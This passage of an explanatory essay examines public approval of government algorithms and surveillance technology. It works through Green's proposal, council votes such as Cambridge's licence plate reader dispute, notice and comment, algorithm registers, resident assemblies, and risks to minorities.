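Green suggests modeling approval on existing procedures, such as a council vote for cities and "notice and comment" for state and federal agencies. Green expects public approval to change who answers for mistakes, because leaders who have defended an algorithm in public would find it harder to blame the official who failed to catch its errors. Debate after a failure would turn to whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm at all.

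### The council vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Under an ordinance Cambridge passed in 2018, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must first write a report on its purpose, its likely effects and the rules for using it. The city publishes the report, and the council discusses it at a public meeting, then votes to approve or reject it. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that helped write the ordinance, departments cannot fund, acquire or use the technology without this approval. They also need a new vote before putting technology they already own to a new use.

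In February 2025 the police asked for licence plate readers, drones and a device that extracts data from locked phones. Nearly 30 residents objected, many of them worried that the federal government would obtain the data and use it against immigrants. Josephy and Shugart reported in *City Council Approves Surveillance Technologies Despite Resident Pushback* that the council approved the plate readers by six votes to three, also approved the phone device, and sent the drones to a committee.

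The mayor and vice mayor voted yes but signalled they would move to withdraw permission if the police misused the technology, according to the local news site Cambridge Day (2025). A month later, a city lawyer said the council had no such power, because the ordinance did not explicitly let it revoke an approval. Kade Crockford of the ACLU replied that letting the council revoke approvals had been the "explicit intention". A reader commenting on Cambridge Day's article quoted a clause that lets the council "disapprove further use" after an annual report. If the quotation is accurate, the council did have a way to withdraw its approval.

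In September, Cambridge councillors asked the city to reassess the plate readers before switching them on, but in October Cambridge Day reported that they were already running. The council unanimously asked the city to turn them off, and the city took down all 16 (City of Cambridge, *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination*, 2025). At a December meeting covered by Cambridge Day, the police commissioner said that the supplier, Flock Safety, had since put up two more cameras. The company blamed an old work order, and the city ended the contract.

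The ordinance let residents object before the police got the readers, and it gave councillors a reason to keep watching afterwards. But the council had to act twice to stop a system it had approved eight months earlier, and even then the supplier installed more cameras.

### What happened in other cities

San Francisco passed a similar law in 2019. Departments had until December of that year to propose a policy for each surveillance technology they already used. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that the city had 53 approved policies by August 2024, but 31 of the older technologies still had none. The police owned 22 of those. Departments that missed the deadline could keep using their older technologies, because the law allowed it until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature,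 decided on a policy.

The audit counted only policies that the Board adopted, not proposals that it refused or amended, so it gives no approval rate. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because the Board might approve whatever it receives, or departments might not propose things they expect it to refuse.

San Diego's 2022 law gave departments one year to get approval for every technology they already had. A report by the City of San Diego put the number at roughly 400, which would have meant almost eight approvals a week. As the deadline approached, many had not started the process, and the council postponed the deadline by three years, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2024).

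Public approval rules protect people only if somebody can enforce them. In Boston, police repeatedly acquired and used surveillance tools without the permission that a 2021 ordinance requires. Miller (2026) reported in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* that all but one of the city's councillors had signed on to amendments meant to stop this. Denver's council unanimously refused to extend a contract for license plate readers, but the mayor extended it anyway, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

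San Francisco has also weakened its rules. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which exempted police body cameras, public safety cameras and drones used in vehicle pursuits. It also let the police use other new technology for up to a year before proposing a policy, and keep using it until the Board decides. Approval for this other technology now comes after adoption, the opposite of what Green wants. In December 2024 the Board replaced yearly reports on each technology with one combined report per department every two years.

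Other cities are still adopting such laws. Quincy, near Boston, gave its councillors more control over surveillance technology in November 2026 (Boston 25 News, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*, 2026).

### How much the reports tell a council

A council deciding whether to keep a technology needs to know how well it works. The San Francisco auditors checked annual reports on 12 technologies. All had arrived on time, but some were nearly useless. The fire department's report on its drones stated only, "The technology has been used according to policy."

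San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts they had received from gunshot detectors, which are microphones that alert police to sounds that may be gunfire. San Jose's report for 2023 was more useful because it also gave the outcomes. Of 270 alerts, 172 were real gunfire, 51 were false alarms and 10 were duplicates, and the police could not classify the other 37. Excluding the duplicates and unclassified alerts, about 77% were real. A councillor can use that figure to judge whether it is worth sending officers to each alert.

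In a City of Cambridge (2020) report on software that tracks news coverage, the department answered "No" when asked whether it had shared data and "None" when asked about complaints. Both answers could easily be true. But unless the report describes how the department checked, a council can't tell whether the department looked and found no problems or didn't look.

Green's first stage is meant to prevent the same problem with human oversight, by requiring agencies to produce test results before the vote.

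### Notice and comment

US federal agencies already make regulations through a public process. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, considers them, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, where judges often look at whether the agency responded to the comments. Green wants to extend this procedure to algorithms, and notes that agencies skipped it for some algorithms that later harmed people.

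Suppose a federal benefit agency proposes a fraud score and cites the vendor's claim of 95% accuracy. A statistician comments that software that flagged nobody would be even more accurate, as in the earlier fraud example. The agency could test the score on randomly chosen claims or explain why the objection is wrong. If it ignored the comment and adopted the score, a court could send the decision back. One well-argued comment can therefore matter more than a thousand that only express dislike, though councillors voting on a system may care more about how many people object.

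However, the agency still makes the final decision. It has to answer its critics but doesn't need their consent, so notice and comment is a weaker form of approval than Green's description of the second stage suggests. The Act also exempts rules about public benefits. To put every federal benefit algorithm through the process, Congress would have to remove that exemption or write a separate requirement.

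Either model would also need a rule for software updates. If every update required a new round of comments or another vote, an agency that discovered a fault like the missing farm-work check at Brazil's INSS would have to keep refusing valid claims while it waited. It would be better to let agencies repair faults immediately and report them afterwards, but require fresh approval for changes such as a lower cut-off that sends more people to investigators.

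### Publishing without asking for approval

Some governments only require agencies to disclose their algorithms. One way to do this is through an algorithm register, a public list of the systems an agency uses, such as the one Canada launched in 2025. Portland, Oregon, took a similar approach to surveillance in 2023, when its council ordered a citywide inventory and privacy assessments for new purchases (Smart City PDX's *Portland City Council unanimously passes a surveillance technologies policy*). The original 2024 version of New York State's LOADinG Act, which legislators have since amended, required state agencies to publish impact assessments of automated decision systems, but not to get anyone's approval.

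| | What the agency must do | Who decides | What can happen if it ignores objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Publish a report and defend it at a public meeting | Elected councillors | The council can refuse |
| Notice and comment | Publish a proposal and answer the comments | The agency | A court can send the decision back |
| Register | Publish an entry | The agency | Bad publicity |

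Disclosure is still useful. Before Boston's police published their first annual surveillance report in 2024, residents had to file public records requests to learn what surveillance tools the police were using, and these took a long time and did not always succeed, as Crockford told GBH (2024). But people often learn about software from a register only after the agency has bought it and trained its staff, when changing plans is most expensive.

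San Jose combines the two approaches. Its privacy office rates each proposed use by how sensitive the data is, whether people consent, and whether the result could be used to punish them. The office can approve low-risk uses itself, but high-risk ones need public outreach and council review. San Francisco put a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. Its auditors recommended a risk-based system, but the Board of Supervisors rejected the idea, saying the city already took such an approach in practice.

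San Jose's approach seems sensible for algorithms too, because a council that had to vote on every tool, including spelling checkers, would have little time to review systems that score people for fraud. But the agency that wants a system shouldn't rate its risk, as agencies in Canada do.

### Do councillors know enough to decide?

Few councillors could check a vendor's statistics. In Oakland, both the Privacy Advisory Commission and the council review each surveillance technology, according to Ozer of the ACLU of California. EFF argues that every council with a law requiring approval needs an expert body to advise it. Review takes staff. San Francisco assigned one full-time employee to administer its law, while San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

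Part of the decision doesn't require technical knowledge. In the earlier fraud example, reviewers using the score would find 675 frauds a year and put 2,550 innocent people under investigation. Experts have to establish whether those numbers are right, but it is a political question whether catching the frauds justifies investigating that many innocent people, and councillors are at least as well placed to answer it as the agency's data team.

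Lack of expertise is a stronger objection to human oversight than to public approval. A benefits officer with 12 minutes for a file knows no more about the software than a councillor does and, unlike a council, can't commission a study. A council also has to understand the system only once, not for every claim. But a council's mistake affects everybody, while an officer's affects one claimant.

### Who takes part?

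Cambridge's experience with gunshot detectors shows how hard it is to involve more than a few people. In May 2026, the council voted to remove its ShotSpotter system because of privacy concerns. In July someone fatally shot a city employee, and in August the council voted six to three to restore the system temporarily (Burrell, 2026, *Cambridge city council reverses course, brings back controversial gunfire detection technology*). Residents complained that the council wasn't listening to them, so it set up a 40-person assembly to advise it.

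Cambridge invited 15,000 households to join its surveillance technology assembly, and about 3% responded. It then drew the 40 members by lottery from more than 400 volunteers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Selects 40 Residents for Surveillance Tech Assembly Through Lottery* (2026). The lottery keeps activists from filling the assembly, but it can't include households that never replied, and people who work evenings or distrust the city may be less likely to volunteer.

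Those who did join heard from activists, researchers, officials and relatives of people affected by gun violence, and disagreed with one another. One member said at the second meeting that cameras made her feel safe walking at night, while another asked whether better lighting might work instead (The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Surveillance Technology Resident Assembly Weighs ShotSpotter, Security Cameras in Second Meeting* (2026)). This is a better discussion than a two-minute comment at a council meeting usually allows. At its last session, in December 2026, the assembly was to vote on recommendations about gunshot detection and overnight cameras in parks (City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Civic Assembly to Finalize Recommendations for City Council in Last Session* (2026)), though the council still makes the decision.

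Low participation is a problem for both public comment and review on request, but it does more damage in review on request. Even if few residents comment on a fraud score, one of them may find a serious flaw that the agency can fix for everyone. But when few claimants ask for a review, the rest remain without their money.

### Majorities and minorities

Voters can approve a system because its harms fall on other people. For example, a fraud score might be used on 100,000 claimants, of whom 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. It might speed up payments for most claimants but wrongly send investigators to 2,000, of whom 1,500 are from the minority. The error would affect 15% of minority claimants and about 0.6% of the others. A council that simply followed the majority's wishes would approve the score because most claimants would benefit.

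San Francisco's Proposition E shows that voters may loosen controls on the police even when some residents face greater risks than others. The city's auditors warned that exempting criminal justice departments made those departments more likely to profile groups by race or religion. In Cambridge, undocumented immigrants were among the people with the most to fear from the plate readers, but they could not vote for the councillors deciding the matter.

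Public approval therefore can't replace discrimination law or Green's red lines, which forbid some uses however popular they are. When the agency has to publish error rates for each group, public approval can make the harm visible, but only if the councillors care about those figures.

Human oversight doesn't solve this problem either. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell that the score flags 15% of a minority. A reviewer who shares the majority's prejudices may also find the wrongful flags convincing.

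### Can approval protect a bad system?

Green criticises human oversight for making flawed algorithms look acceptable. A council vote could do the same, perhaps more effectively, because an agency can answer complaints by pointing out that elected representatives approved its system. Agency leaders could also use the vote to shift blame to the councillors.

A council, however, can refuse the whole system or demand changes first, whereas a reviewer can reject only individual outputs. Councillors also vote under their own names. If they approved a fraud score after reading a report that its reviewers caught only a tenth of its errors, residents would know whom to hold responsible. Without such a figure in the report, the vote would be little more than an endorsement.

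The danger is greatest when an approval lasts indefinitely, as Cambridge's lawyers thought it did. In Davis, California, the council decides every year whether to renew its approval of each technology (City of Davis' *Surveillance Technology*). A council could likewise approve a benefit algorithm for one year and renew the approval only if a new audit showed that reviewers still corrected more errors than they created. The agency would have to stop using the algorithm when the approval expired. If it could continue while waiting for a vote, as San Francisco's departments could with their older technologies, it would have little reason to hurry with the audit.
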